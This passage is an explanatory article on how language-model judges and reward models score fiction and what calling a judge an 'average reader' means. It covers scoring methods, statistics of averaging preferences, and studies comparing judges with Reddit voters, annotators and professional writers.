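# Language-model judges as average readers of creative writing

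## How does a language model judge a story?

A language-model judge (or "judge") is a language model prompted to score a text or choose the better of two. Researchers use judges to evaluate chat answers, summaries, and now stories and poems. The scores are used to rank models on public leaderboards. They also serve as the reward in training, where an algorithm adjusts a second model, the writing model, so that its stories score higher.

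A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It writes by drawing a token from those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process. In pretraining, developers train the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. Typically, the model first learns to imitate example answers, then trains on pairs of answers in which somebody has marked the better one. Finally, it goes through reinforcement learning, where it produces its own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A judge is often a general-purpose assistant with special instructions.

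The same probabilities give a measure of how predictable a text is, its perplexity. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(token given everything before it) ).

After "She poured herself a cup of", a model gives "coffee" a high probability and "gravel" almost none, so the sentence that ends in "coffee" has the lower perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Perplexity depends on the model as well as the text, so two models may give the same story different values. Judges do not normally report perplexity, so researchers compute it separately to test whether a judge gives higher marks to predictable prose.

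### No answer to check

A program can grade a mathematics answer by comparing it with the correct one, and it can grade code by running tests, but fiction has no such check. Fein, Russo and colleagues point out in *LitBench* (2025), which tests judges on fiction, that two authors can write different, equally valid stories from the same prompt. Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE count the word sequences that a text shares with a reference text, though a good story may share almost none. Li, Lei and colleagues object in *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) that such counts miss coherence and originality.

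The remaining option is to ask human readers. Fein and colleagues consider experts with a rubric reliable but too expensive for the amount of text that models produce. Li and colleagues add that human raters often disagree with one another about stories. The two papers differ slightly on this point, because Fein and colleagues also cite psychological research that found high agreement among expert writers ranking poetry and prose, which they see as a shared preference that a model could learn. The more readers agree, the more sense it makes to call a judge right or wrong about a story.

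*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), which tests its trained models on creative writing, cautions that the "true" order of a set of stories is not always well defined. Its evaluation samples the judge seven times, which averages out the randomness in the judge's answers but cannot remove real ambiguity about which story is better.

### A score against a rubric

Suppose a user asks a writing model for a story about the sale of a house, narrated by the piano, and the model writes 500 words. The simplest way to have a language model judge the story is to paste it into a prompt with a list of criteria.

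*Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (2026) includes such a prompt. It first tells the model that it is an expert evaluator of creative writing. It then lists four criteria and describes four quality levels for each, from Novice to Exceptional. The top level for originality requires "highly original, unpredictable twists". The user's request and the story come next, followed by instructions to weigh the four criteria together, write three to five sentences of analysis and finish with a whole number from 1 to 100. The judge in that paper is Claude Opus 4.7, a model from the AI company Anthropic. For the piano story, the output would be a short paragraph and a score such as 71.

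*The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) uses a different kind of rubric. Judges mark craft, structure, originality, genre effectiveness and characterization separately, each from 1 to 5. On a separate checklist, each explicit requirement of the task gets 0, 0.5 or 1, and these scores don't affect the quality marks. If the user had asked for the piano to end up in a school and the story left it in the street, the story would lose points on the checklist but could still get a 5 for craft. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra did most of the scoring, so a few of the story pairs had marks from different judges. The main conclusions held when the researchers reran the analysis on the 914 pairs that had a single judge.

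A panel of judges can also score a story. The programmer Lech Mazur's story benchmark, described on Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing* page, originally had seven judges answer 16 questions about each story and reported the mean on a scale from 0 to 10. Each model tested wrote 500 stories, and each story had to use ten assigned elements, including a character, an object and a tone.

A rubric score reflects the tastes of both the person who wrote the criteria and the judge model. If the criteria reward unpredictable twists, for example, the score still depends on which twists the model classifies as unpredictable.

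### A choice between two stories

The judge can instead receive two stories and name the better one. Fein and colleagues give the judge a prompt with the evaluation criteria and two stories labelled A and B. The judge writes an explanation, then a verdict of "A" or "B". The order of the stories affects the judge's choice, so the researchers run every pair in both orders and average the results. The wording of the prompt also affects the choice, so they wrote five versions by hand and kept the one that did best on a validation sample. The neutral labels avoid another bias, since Haverals and Martin found in *The Human-Authorship Halo* (2026) that telling a judge which text is AI-generated strongly shifts its choices.

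Asking a judge to choose between two stories gets around score compression, a weakness of scales in which nearly every competent story gets a 7. But the choice doesn't show whether the winner is any good. Ranking fifty models this way means combining thousands of choices into ratings, which then depend on which models are included. Mazur's benchmark has since switched from the 0–10 scale to such comparisons. Epoch AI, which tracks AI capabilities over time, froze its copy at the last 0–10 leaderboard, from August 2025, because under the new system a model's rating can change even if its stories don't.

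### A single number from a reward model

A reward model takes in a text, without a rubric, and returns one number, r, without an explanation. To build one, Fein and colleagues start from an ordinary language model, add a layer that turns its internal state at the end of the text into a number, and retrain the whole model on pairs of stories with a known winner. The pairs come from a Reddit forum for short fiction, and the winner is the story with more upvotes.

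The link between the numbers and the winners is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ converts any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. If the piano story scores 2 and a rival scores 1, the formula gives the piano story a 73% chance of winning. A gap of 3 would make it 95%, and equal scores would make it 50%. Training minimizes −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). This loss is about 0.31 when the model scores the chosen story 1 point above the rejected one and about 1.31 when it scores it 1 point below, and the correction is larger in the second case.

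The formula depends only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every story's score would change no prediction, and a score of 2 means nothing by itself. The formula also has no term for who is reading. If half the labelers love talking pianos and the other half can't stand them, the model still has to give the story a single score.

The generative reward model is a hybrid, a judge with extra training in judging. Li and colleagues started with more than 4,000 story pairs on which professional screenwriters had marked the better continuation. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then wrote out reasons and a verdict for each pair, with the continuations shown in both orders. Li and colleagues kept only the pairs where both verdicts matched the screenwriter's choice, about 1,400 in all, and trained the new judge to imitate the reasoning on those. They then used reinforcement learning to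 train it on the remaining human-labeled pairs and on new pairs where several leading models had all agreed. The judge's training data therefore reflects both the screenwriters' taste and the preferences that the leading models share.

### From verdict to reward

AI feedback means labels or rewards that come from a model instead of a person. Bai and colleagues introduced the idea in 2022 with a method called Constitutional AI. According to Fein and colleagues, the method made it cheaper to align a model with human preferences by replacing people with language models in the feedback process. When a language model judges fiction, its judgments likewise stand in for people's literary taste.

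In the common version of the training, the writing model produces a group of stories for the same prompt and the judge scores each one. The algorithm then computes an advantage for story i,

A_i = r_i − mean(r),

where the mean runs over the group. Say that four piano stories score 62, 70, 71 and 77. The mean is 70, so the advantages are −8, 0, +1 and +7. Training then makes the words of the fourth story more likely and those of the first less likely, roughly in proportion. Every word in a story gets the same advantage, and a stale simile in the fourth story gains along with the rest of it.

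Subtracting the mean cancels any error that the judge makes equally on every story in the group. A judge that scores every story ten points too low therefore trains the writing model exactly as a fair judge would. Only the order of the stories and the gaps between their scores affect training.

The standard algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Li and colleagues present GRPO in this form but subtract only the mean when they train their judge. The division is a problem for fiction because a one-point difference, which may be noise in the judge, then affects the writing model as much as a twenty-point difference. Four stories with scores of 70, 70, 71 and 71 get advantages of −1, −1, +1 and +1, and so do four stories with scores of 60, 60, 80 and 80.

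If all the scores in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. *RARE* (2026) addresses a version of this problem. In its writing experiment, each prompt starts with five yes-or-no criteria, and the writing model produces eight texts per prompt. Once all eight meet a criterion, it no longer separates them, so another model, GPT-5.4, replaces it with a harder one. *UniCreative* (2026) also avoids a fixed rubric by having its reward model write criteria for each task.

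Nobody hires readers for this scoring because there is too much of it. The *RARE* experiment ran for 200 steps, with 32 prompts per step and eight texts per prompt, for a total of 51,200 texts. GPT-4.1-mini, a small, cheap model, scored them.

### EQ-Bench Creative Writing

The creative-writing test of EQ-Bench, a family of benchmarks by the developer Sam Paech, is a widely used example of ranking. EQ-Bench's home page lists version 3 of the test, which researchers were still running in November 2026. *Creative Writing v3ってなんだ?*, an undated Japanese guide that quotes the benchmark's documentation, explains that a third version was needed because the judge could no longer tell the best models apart under the second. The prompts in version 3 therefore target what models do badly, such as humor, romance, the position of bodies and objects in space, and unusual first-person narrators.

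A model answers each of 32 prompts three times, producing 96 pieces. The judge scores every piece against a rubric, and these scores give the model a provisional place in the ranking. Then the judge compares the model's pieces with those of models near that place. For each of nine criteria, it names a winner and marks the margin with one to five plus signs. A version of Glicko, a rating system from chess, turns the wins and margins into a rating, and the comparisons continue until the rating settles. To keep the scale steady, DeepSeek-R1 is fixed at 1500 and the much smaller ministral-3b at 200. A full run costs about $10.

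Three of the nine criteria prohibit clichés, showy vocabulary and too much metaphor. They are meant to stop the judge from rewarding ornate prose, but they also build one particular taste into the test. The documentation calls the test "not objective" and warns that the judge has its own taste and may favor its own writing.

The standard judge for "Creative Writing v3" is Claude Sonnet 4, according to both the guide and *Spoiler Alert* (2026), a paper on narrative tension. But *SPARD* (2026) used Claude 3.7, so two published scores on the test may come from different judges.

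*Spoiler Alert* also criticizes the test's design. To keep long stories from gaining an advantage, the test cuts every piece at 4,000 characters, perhaps 700 words, so longer stories lose their endings. *New Yorker* fiction does score well above amateur writing on the rubric's criteria closest to tension. But *Spoiler Alert* argues that the rubric cannot distinguish a great story from one that merely has good prose, because an inventive premise can earn a high score for surprise even if the plot is entirely predictable.

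The judge's ranking of models also follows their general ability surprisingly closely. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between EQ-Bench creative-writing ratings and scores on MMLU-Pro, an exam of knowledge and reasoning. The correlation is even higher, 0.87, for Chatbot Arena's creative-writing ranking, which is based on users' votes. Either stronger models do write better, or people and language-model judges both reward cleverness over literary quality.

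EQ-Bench has a separate test for judges, called Judgemark. In the first version, according to EQ-Bench, the candidate judge receives a writing prompt, an exemplary response, the text to be scored and detailed instructions, and it marks the text on 36 narrow criteria. It does this for 19 texts from each of 19 models. The final score averages four quantities, each scaled from 0 to 1. Two measure how well the judge's ranking of the 19 models correlates with their standing on EQ-Bench's emotional-intelligence test and on Chatbot Arena. The other two measure how widely the judge spreads the models' scores and how cleanly it separates one model's texts from another's. This formula does not compare the judge's marks with what readers thought of those particular texts, so a judge can do well by spreading the models out in the expected order. The EQ-Bench home page lists a second version, and selfhypnosis-ai's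 *Model Card* for a small creative-writing judge refers to a fourth, also in connection with separating stronger writing from weaker.

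## What does it mean to call a judge an average reader?

The average reader is a notional person whose rating of each story is the mean rating of a population of real readers. If reader i gives text x the rating u_i(x), and there are n readers, the average reader's rating is

m(x) = (1/n) × Σ u_i(x).

The definition must specify a population, since Reddit users and screenwriters may rank the same stories differently. The average reader need not match any actual person. Suppose ten readers rate two stories from 1 to 10. All ten give story A a 7, while four give story B a 10 and six give it a 4. The average reader rates A at 7 and B at 6.4, though nobody's rating of B was within two points of 6.4.

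### Mean, median or majority

When developers tune a judge on human ratings, they pick an error measure, and the measure determines which summary of the readers the judge learns. Say that the judge must give story B a single score s. Under squared error its average penalty is

(1/n) × Σ (s − u_i)² = (s − m)² + the variance of the readers' ratings.

Only the first term depends on s, so the best score is the mean, 6.4. Under absolute error, the best score is the median, which for B is 4. A score of 4 is off from the ten ratings by 2.4 points on average, compared with 2.88 for a score of 6.4. If the training label is the story that most readers prefer, the judge learns to pick A, and it would learn the same thing from a 10 to 0 vote as from this 6 to 4 vote.

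The results for the mean and the median are standard in statistics. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, shows how much they can matter with a simulated asset whose price is usually low and occasionally very high. One forecaster knows the process and always predicts the true mean, while another predicts 0.05 every day. The constant forecast has a much higher squared error (7.61 against 5.07) but a slightly lower absolute error (0.96 against 0.97). If most readers find some stories dull and a few adore them, a judge could get a low absolute error in the same way, by ignoring the few.

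Reward models learn from choices instead of ratings, so they average readers differently. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a model trained with the Bradley-Terry formula on a mixed population ranks texts by their Borda count, the average probability that a text wins against the alternatives. With only two stories, the Borda count is each story's share of the vote. If story A wins 6 to 4, the fitted gap between the scores is ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41.

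So far the mean and the vote both favor A. If the six low ratings of B rise from 4 to 6, B's mean becomes 7.6, which beats A's, but the same six people still prefer A and the reward model's gap is still 0.41. A choice records which story a reader liked more, but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the order of the means from choices alone, even with unlimited data. Under mild conditions, choices do give the same order as the means if readers' deviations from the mean follow the same distribution for every text. That seems a poor assumption for fiction, where one story can divide readers much more than another.

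Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the single reward model as the utility function of a "mythical user" and ask whether pleasing this user pleases real users even on average. They measure distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best average utility any one model could achieve to the average utility the training method achieves. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and a parameter β sets how reliably people choose what they prefer. For large β, every method has a distortion of at least about β/2 when each user supplies one comparison. Standard reward-model training has a distortion of at least about β, which can grow exponentially in β when training must keep the new model close to the original. Distortion may be much lower in real populations, but collecting labels from many people isn't enough to make a reward model an average reader.

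### How validation favors the average

Researchers choose among models and prompts by checking scores against human ratings, which selects for an average reader even when nobody has tuned the judge on story ratings. In *CLIN* (2026), five people rated 200 short Persian literary texts from 1 to 3, and the paper uses their average scores as the reference for testing judges, so the judge that comes closest to those averages ranks highest. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) say in *AltRA-Test* that the usual reference elsewhere is a majority vote.

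A more careful procedure has the same tendency. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) holds out one human rater at a time and checks whether the judge or that person is closer to the remaining raters. The judge passes if, for at least half of the raters, it does about as well as the held-out person or better, with some allowance for its lower cost.

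Take story B with its original ratings, and a judge that scores it 6.4. Hold out a reader who gave it a 10. The judge's root-mean-square distance from the other nine is 2.9, and the held-out reader's is 4.9. Hold out a reader who gave it a 4, and the distances are 3.0 and 4.0. The judge beats all ten readers with a score that none of them would give. (The real test pools many texts, so one divisive story would not decide it.)

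Omar and colleagues replace one rating in a small human panel with the judge's and pass the judge if disagreement in the panel grows by no more than about 10%. Judges passed in only 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset. But the test is based on the signal that raters share, and they warn that a judge can pass while being out of line with a smaller group. They suggest running the test separately within each group.

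### What one score leaves out

With the original ratings, if everyone gets story A, the average rating is 7. If B's four fans get B and the other six readers get A, the average is (4 × 10 + 6 × 7) / 10 = 8.2. A judge that predicts only mean ratings cannot make this assignment, even if its predictions are perfect, because B's mean of 6.4 could also come from ten readers who all found it passable.

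In the altered ratings, where the six readers give B a 6, the reward model picks A, which averages 7. A judge that ranks by mean rating picks B, which averages 7.6. If each reader gets the story they prefer, the average is again 8.2. Half of the reward model's 1.2-point loss comes from learning the majority vote instead of the mean rating, and better training could recover it. The other half comes from using one ranking for all readers.

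Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, object that studies of AI fiction treat averaged ratings as an objective measure of quality and disagreement as noise. (According to Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, current training pipelines tend to make a similar assumption.) Marco and colleagues instead give each reader j a separate function,

U_j(x) = Σ_f w_jf × x_f,

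where x_f is the amount of feature f in the text, such as sentence length or lexical diversity, and w_jf is how much reader j cares about it. In practice they fit a more flexible model to each reader's ratings. The average reader is what remains after averaging these functions, and two readers who want opposite things from a sentence may cancel out.

### Why aim for the average anyway?

Writing for a broad audience is legitimate, as when a magazine prints one version of a story for all its subscribers. In *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity*, Gwern complains that "preference learning" only predicts mass popularity. But Gwern grants that Hallmark movies have their place, and objects to models that can produce nothing else.

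The mean of n readers' ratings is also less noisy than a single rating, which reflects the reader's mood and fatigue as well as the story. If the readers' errors are independent with variance σ², their mean has an error variance of σ²/n, so averaging ten ratings cuts the typical error to about a third of a single reader's.

Average ratings can help predict an individual's taste. *Social learning strategies for matters of taste* (Analytis, Barkoczi and Herzog, 2017) used data on 14,000 people who had each rated the same 100 jokes. Copying a random other person's ratings predicted which of two jokes someone would prefer about 54% of the time. The average rating in a 250-person community was right more than 70% of the time for people with mainstream tastes, but did worse than chance for people with alternative tastes. Giving more weight to people with similar tastes predicted better than the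 plain average only once a person had rated about 15 jokes.

*The wisdom of crowds in matters of taste* (Müller-Trede, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2018) found similar benefits in two laboratory studies of music and short films. IESE Insight's *Taste Test* reports that 10 to 15 well-chosen opinions may be enough. A judge usually has no information about the tastes of the readers it scores stories for. The mean is then a sensible default, though the case for it weakens as the judge gets more information about the reader.

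### Three claims and their tests

People use "the judge is an average reader" to make different claims, which need different evidence. They may mean that the judge's scores match the mean of real readers' scores, that its own taste is bland, or that it gives everything a 7.

| Claim | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| The judge reproduces the mean of real readers | Its scores track the mean of a new panel, and it agrees with individual readers more than they agree with one another | It favors a kind of story that the panel rates no higher, or readers predict one another better than it predicts them |
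| The judge has one stable taste of its own, which matches no population | Its preferences recur across runs and new texts, and no group of readers tested shares them | Its preferences change from run to run, or it matches some group's mean as well as a member of that group does |
| The judge compresses its scores | Its scores vary less than the panel's mean ratings of the same texts | Its scores vary as much as those means |

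The first two claims exclude each other for any given population, while compression is compatible with either.

A judge that reproduces the mean reader's ratings should agree with readers more than they agree with one another, because averaging cancels idiosyncrasies and keeps what readers share. If two readers' ratings correlate at ρ on average, the mean of a large panel correlates with a single reader at roughly √ρ. In the joke data, Analytis and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.11 between two people and 0.33 between a person and a perfectly average rater, which matches √0.11 to two decimal places.

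*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) reports figures that allow this test, though for question answering in Indian languages rather than fiction. Two human raters correlated at 0.357 on how natural the language was, so an average reader should correlate at about 0.60 with a single rater. The five judges averaged 0.207. Even on task quality, the easiest criterion to check, the judges reached 0.418, while human raters reached 0.474 with one another and an average reader should reach about 0.69. These judges were therefore not average readers of that material.

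Judges and people have to be compared with the same target. On task quality, the judges' correlation rises from 0.418 to 0.519 when the target is the mean of three raters instead of a single rater. Comparing 0.519 with the 0.474 correlation between individual people would make the judges look better than human. Mukherjee and colleagues avoid this by holding out one rater and comparing both the judge and that rater with the mean of the other two.

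There is decent evidence that each judge has a stable taste of its own. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 judges compare 50,013 pairs of responses, mostly ordinary assistant answers, both overall and on 87 attributes such as clarity and detail. They used these comparisons to estimate how much weight each judge puts on each attribute. Estimates for the same judge from two halves of the data agreed closely (a reliability of 0.911 to 0.986). The weights of different judges correlated at 0.609, so their priorities differed but had a good deal in common. *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity* (2026) likewise finds that each model applies distinct standards when rating creative ideas.

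Single scores are much less stable. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), judges rated each response ten times, and at least 20% of the ratings differed from the most frequent score. A test for stable taste should therefore average over repeated runs.

Showing that the taste matches no population is harder, since nobody can recruit every population. A common argument is that judges agree with one another more than with people. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) found this in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* on all seven of their datasets with graded scales, including learner essays and dialogue. But they point out that noisy human labels or an offset shared by the judges could produce the same pattern. A stronger test would look for a group of readers whose mean the judge matches.

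Compression means that a judge's scores shrink the gaps between essays. In *MAGIC* (2025), for example, model scores for essays stayed near the middle of the scale, while human scores covered the whole range. A judge can be harsh without compressing scores, because lowering every score by the same amount leaves the gaps intact. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that the severity of 12 essay judges differed by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale, but such a difference is not by itself evidence of compression.

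A perfect average reader's scores also look compressed when compared with an individual's, because averaging narrows their spread. The ten readers' original ratings run from 4 to 10, but their means for the two stories are 6.4 and 7. For a large panel, the spread of the means is again roughly √ρ times that of a single reader. Mukherjee and colleagues report that judges' scores had 0.73 of a single rater's spread for language and 0.69 for task quality, and count this as compression. But a perfect average reader would have about 0.60 and 0.69, so those judges used at least as much of the scale as an average reader should.

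Widening the spread of a judge's scores doesn't necessarily change which texts it prefers. On a separate set of health questions, Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned three judges on human labels, which raised the spread of their scores from 0.32 to 1.07 times the human level, but their correlation with the human ratings rose only from 0.08 to 0.13.

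## Which human readers do judges agree with?

Studies have compared judges with very different groups of people, including Reddit voters, trained annotators, crowd workers and professional writers. Most of these studies show the judge pairs of texts and measure its accuracy, which is how often it picks the text that people preferred. Random guessing would score 50%.

### Reddit voters

Untrained judges get one of their best results on stories from Reddit. Fein and colleagues built a test from 2,480 pairs of human-written stories on r/WritingPrompts, where users answer a prompt with a story and other users vote. Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked the story with more upvotes in 73% of pairs. DeepSeek-R1 reached 71% and GPT-4.1 reached 70%, while the smallest open models stayed just below 60%. The best reward models, which were trained on 43,827 similar pairs, reached 78%. All the judges date from 2024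 and 2025.

Upvotes are an imperfect measure of readers' taste. A reader who upvotes one story in a pair may never have seen the other. The total also depends on how many people saw the story, which favors stories posted early. And an upvote, like a choice between two stories, doesn't record how much the reader liked the story.

To deal with the exposure problem, Fein and colleagues kept only pairs in which the more popular story was posted later. They required at least 10 upvotes per story and a clear margin between the two. The longer story initially won 65% of the time, so they dropped pairs until length no longer predicted the winner. These steps matter a good deal. A small reward model levelled off at 65% on the test without the timing rule in its training data, and at 70% without the length correction. But the filters don't change who votes or why. Fein and colleagues note that Reddit's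 users are reportedly more male and more educated than average, and that people also upvote for social reasons.

Some of the candidate prompts told the judge to predict which story Reddit would upvote. If the selected prompt was one of these, the 73% partly measures the judge's ability to predict Reddit's votes rather than its own taste.

A second experiment used AI-written stories. For each of 40 prompts, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories, and the Reddit-trained reward model picked the best and the worst. Between 10 and 13 crowd workers then compared the two. They chose the story ranked best 57% of the time and the one ranked worst 41%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance.

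That is a big drop given that each pair came from opposite ends of the reward model's ranking. Some drop was likely, because one worker's choice is noisier than a total of many votes, and stories from the same model probably differ less than stories by two Redditors. Still, Claude could predict Reddit's preferences among human stories but not workers' preferences among AI stories, which are what judges mostly score.

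### Pairs without obvious mistakes

In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate taste from other differences between texts. Twenty language models answered prompts in 51 categories of writing, and an automated screen discarded the roughly 15% of responses with serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear violations of the prompt. Eleven trained annotators, four for English and seven for Chinese, scored the rest from 0 to 3. The resulting benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, contains the 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs in which at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text, the scores differed by at least one point and the lengths were not too different.

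Fourteen judges averaged 53.9% on these pairs. The best in English was ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro at 68.7%, and OpenAI's o3 scored 48.1%. Seven reward models averaged 58.2%.

It is easy to see why accuracy should fall when the obvious mistakes are gone. Imagine a judge that is good at spotting blunders but has no literary taste at all. Let q be the share of pairs in which one text contains a blunder. If the judge gets 95% of those pairs right and guesses on the others, then

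accuracy = 0.95 × q + 0.5 × (1 − q).

With q = 0.5, the judge scores 72.5% and looks quite perceptive. Take out the pairs with blunders and the same judge scores 50%.

Ying and colleagues think that something like this happens with ordinary reward models, which output a single number. They reach 95% on the objective tasks of RewardBench, a general test where the worse answer is often unsafe or wrong, but averaged 52.7% on WritingPreferenceBench. The two tests differ in many other ways, though, and nobody added the mistakes back to the same pairs to see whether accuracy recovered. The blunder theory also fits the Reddit result poorly. Fein and colleagues read 50 of their pairs and found that bad grammar and incoherence did not generally distinguish the losers, while the winners often had a twist or a good joke.

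Length is probably not the explanation, because the texts were only loosely matched for length. The preferred English texts averaged 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840 (the medians were closer, at 962 and 792), so a judge that simply favored longer texts should have had an advantage.

RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, a reward model that writes out its reasoning before it chooses, scored 81.8% on the English pairs, the highest score in the study, and 73.3% in Chinese. Ying and colleagues conclude that judging taste may require explicit reasoning. I doubt that one model is enough evidence for this conclusion.

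The two other reward models of the same type scored between 50% and 63%. The six reward models other than the winner average about 54.5%, roughly the same as the untrained judges. Reasoning gave the untrained judges no measurable advantage, and in Fein and colleagues' tests it lowered a generative reward model's accuracy from 78% to 72%. The results probably contain a copying error, because two unrelated reward models have identical English scores in all eight genres.

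The averages also mix fiction with product manuals, eulogies and slogans. On fiction alone, the 14 judges averaged about 53% in English and 66% in Chinese, so they detected something about Chinese stories. On Chinese promotional writing, all 14 scored below 50%, with an average near 38%. Guessing would not produce that, so the judges must share a bias toward texts that the annotators marked down. Some of the other differences between genres may be noise. Ying and colleagues stress that one reward model scored 18.2% on Chinese poetry and another 81.8%, but these look like 2 and 9 correct answers out of 11.

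The annotators were not ordinary readers either. They used a rubric in which a well-structured but predictable text scored 2 out of 3 and the top mark required originality and flair. A judge whose scores don't match theirs may still agree with readers who don't mind a predictable story.

Newer judges do only slightly better. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested eight judge configurations on 526 of the same pairs, showing each pair in both orders. Without a rubric, GPT-5.2 scored 53%, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 58% and GLM-5.1 59%. The best was Qwen3-32B, a fairly small open model, at 64% with its reasoning mode on. With 526 pairs, the standard error is about two points, so GPT-5.2 is indistinguishable from chance and Qwen3-32B is clearly above it. A rubric raised GPT-5.2 to 57% and barely changed the others. OpenAI has since released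 stronger models, which these figures do not cover.

### Professional writers

*AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) combined five datasets into the Writing Quality Benchmark, which has 4,729 pairs. GPT-4o scored 41% overall, o1 52% and o3 64%. A small reward model trained on professional writers' edits of AI text scored 74%. The results for each dataset are more informative than the overall scores, which are unweighted averages of the five accuracies, so a dataset of 144 pairs counts as much as one of 1,959.

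| Texts compared | Source of the label | GPT-4o | o3 | Trained reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI paragraphs and their edited versions | Three professional writers | 37.8% | 41.4% | 72.6% |
| *New Yorker* stories and AI stories | Three experts | 56.2% | 85.4% | 80.6% |
| Published paragraphs and AI imitations | Assumed: the published author wins | 7.5% | 67.7% | 99.8% |
| Published paragraphs and student imitations | Assumed: the published author wins | 47.7% | 67.5% | 67.3% |
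| Chatbot answers to creative prompts | Users' votes | 55.4% | 59.6% | 51.0% |

Experts compared the texts in only the first two rows, which hold 1,350 of the pairs. Nobody rated the 1,420 pairs in the third and fourth rows. It is reasonable to guess that a prize-winning author beats an imitation, but that guess is weak evidence of which text a reader would choose.

The third row accounts for GPT-4o's very low total. Without it, GPT-4o averages 49%. A judge can also do well on this row by detecting AI text, which is a different skill from literary judgment. Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector, got every pair in the row right and scored 65% on the whole benchmark, slightly ahead of o3.

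In the paper's example of a mistake on such a pair, the judge chose a language model's paragraph over one by Annie Ernaux, who won the 2022 Nobel Prize in Literature. Ernaux describes a dinner in a restaurant in Tours and the resentment that followed, because the staff looked down on customers who did not order à la carte. In the model's version of the scene, the narrator explains that this was "the precise moment when social class became visible to me". The judge praised the model's paragraph for its emotional depth and tighter focus, and called Ernaux's descriptions literal. Chakrabarty and colleagues present this as a model preferring its own writing. It is a single case chosen to make a point, and o3's 68% on similar pairs suggests that later judges make the mistake less often.

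The first row, where professional writers ranked the versions directly, is harder to dismiss. GPT-4o, o1, DeepSeek-R1 and o3 each agreed with the writers less than half the time (38% to 41%). The writers' preferences were not arbitrary, because a small reward model could learn them from about a thousand edited paragraphs. When nine other writers later ranked new texts, that model agreed with them 66% of the time.

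The last row reverses the pattern. GPT-4o and o3 predicted the votes of ordinary chatbot users somewhat better than chance, while the model that had learned from professional writers did no better than chance. Agreeing with one group of readers evidently doesn't guarantee agreeing with the other.

### Experts and lay readers on the same stories

The datasets in that benchmark differ in their texts as well as their readers. Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas, in *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, mostly avoided this problem by giving the same stories to different raters. Sixty people and 60 language models wrote stories of about five sentences around three cue words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". After the researchers dropped outliers, 431 stories remained. Two experts and three language models (Claude, Gemini and GPT-4) rated all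 of them for creativity on a five-point scale. Groups of five non-experts, from a pool of 96, rated 273 of the stories.

The researchers then fitted a regression for each group to find which properties of a story predicted its rating. The table gives the mean ratings and two of the regression weights. Semantic diversity is a story's average distance in meaning from the other stories on the same cue words.

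| Raters | Human stories | AI stories | Weight on semantic diversity | Weight on number of unique words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.58 | 2.33 | +0.56 | +0.03 |
| Non-experts | 2.45 | 3.65 | −0.32 | +0.37 |
| Judges | 2.41 | 4.26 | −0.58 | +0.42 |

The experts preferred the human stories by 1.25 points, while the non-experts preferred the AI stories by about as much. The judges also preferred the AI stories, by about one and a half times the non-experts' margin. They gave the human stories almost the same average score as the non-experts did, but rated the AI stories 0.6 points higher than the non-experts did.

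The weights suggest a reason. Non-experts and judges gave higher ratings to stories with a larger vocabulary and lower ratings to stories that differed from the rest, whereas experts rated stories that differed higher. But the AI stories in this study had larger vocabularies and were more alike, and the regression has no separate term for who wrote the story. The weights may therefore partly reflect some other quality of AI stories that non-experts and judges enjoyed.

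The "experts" were two psychology graduate students with creative-writing experience, so their ratings are weak evidence about expert taste. They correctly identified whether the author was human or AI 94% of the time, and suspecting that a story was AI-written may have lowered their rating of it. That can't fully explain their ratings, since the non-experts guessed right 81% of the time and still preferred the AI stories.

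### Two types of reader

Earlier studies of AI fiction had reached opposite results. Business students preferred a small model's film synopses to human ones, for example, while literary critics overwhelmingly preferred a novelist's synopses to GPT-4's. Marco and colleagues asked whether differences between readers could explain this. They pooled five datasets, with 1,471 stories and 101 readers in total, and measured 17 features of each text, such as sentence length, reading difficulty, range of topics and changes in mood.

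They first turn each reader's ratings into pairs of texts and record how the two texts differ on the 17 features and which one the reader rated higher. For each reader, they then train a separate random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote on which text the reader would prefer. This gives 17 numbers per reader, one for how much each feature helped to predict the reader's choices. Finally, a clustering algorithm groups readers with similar numbers, without any information about their expertise.

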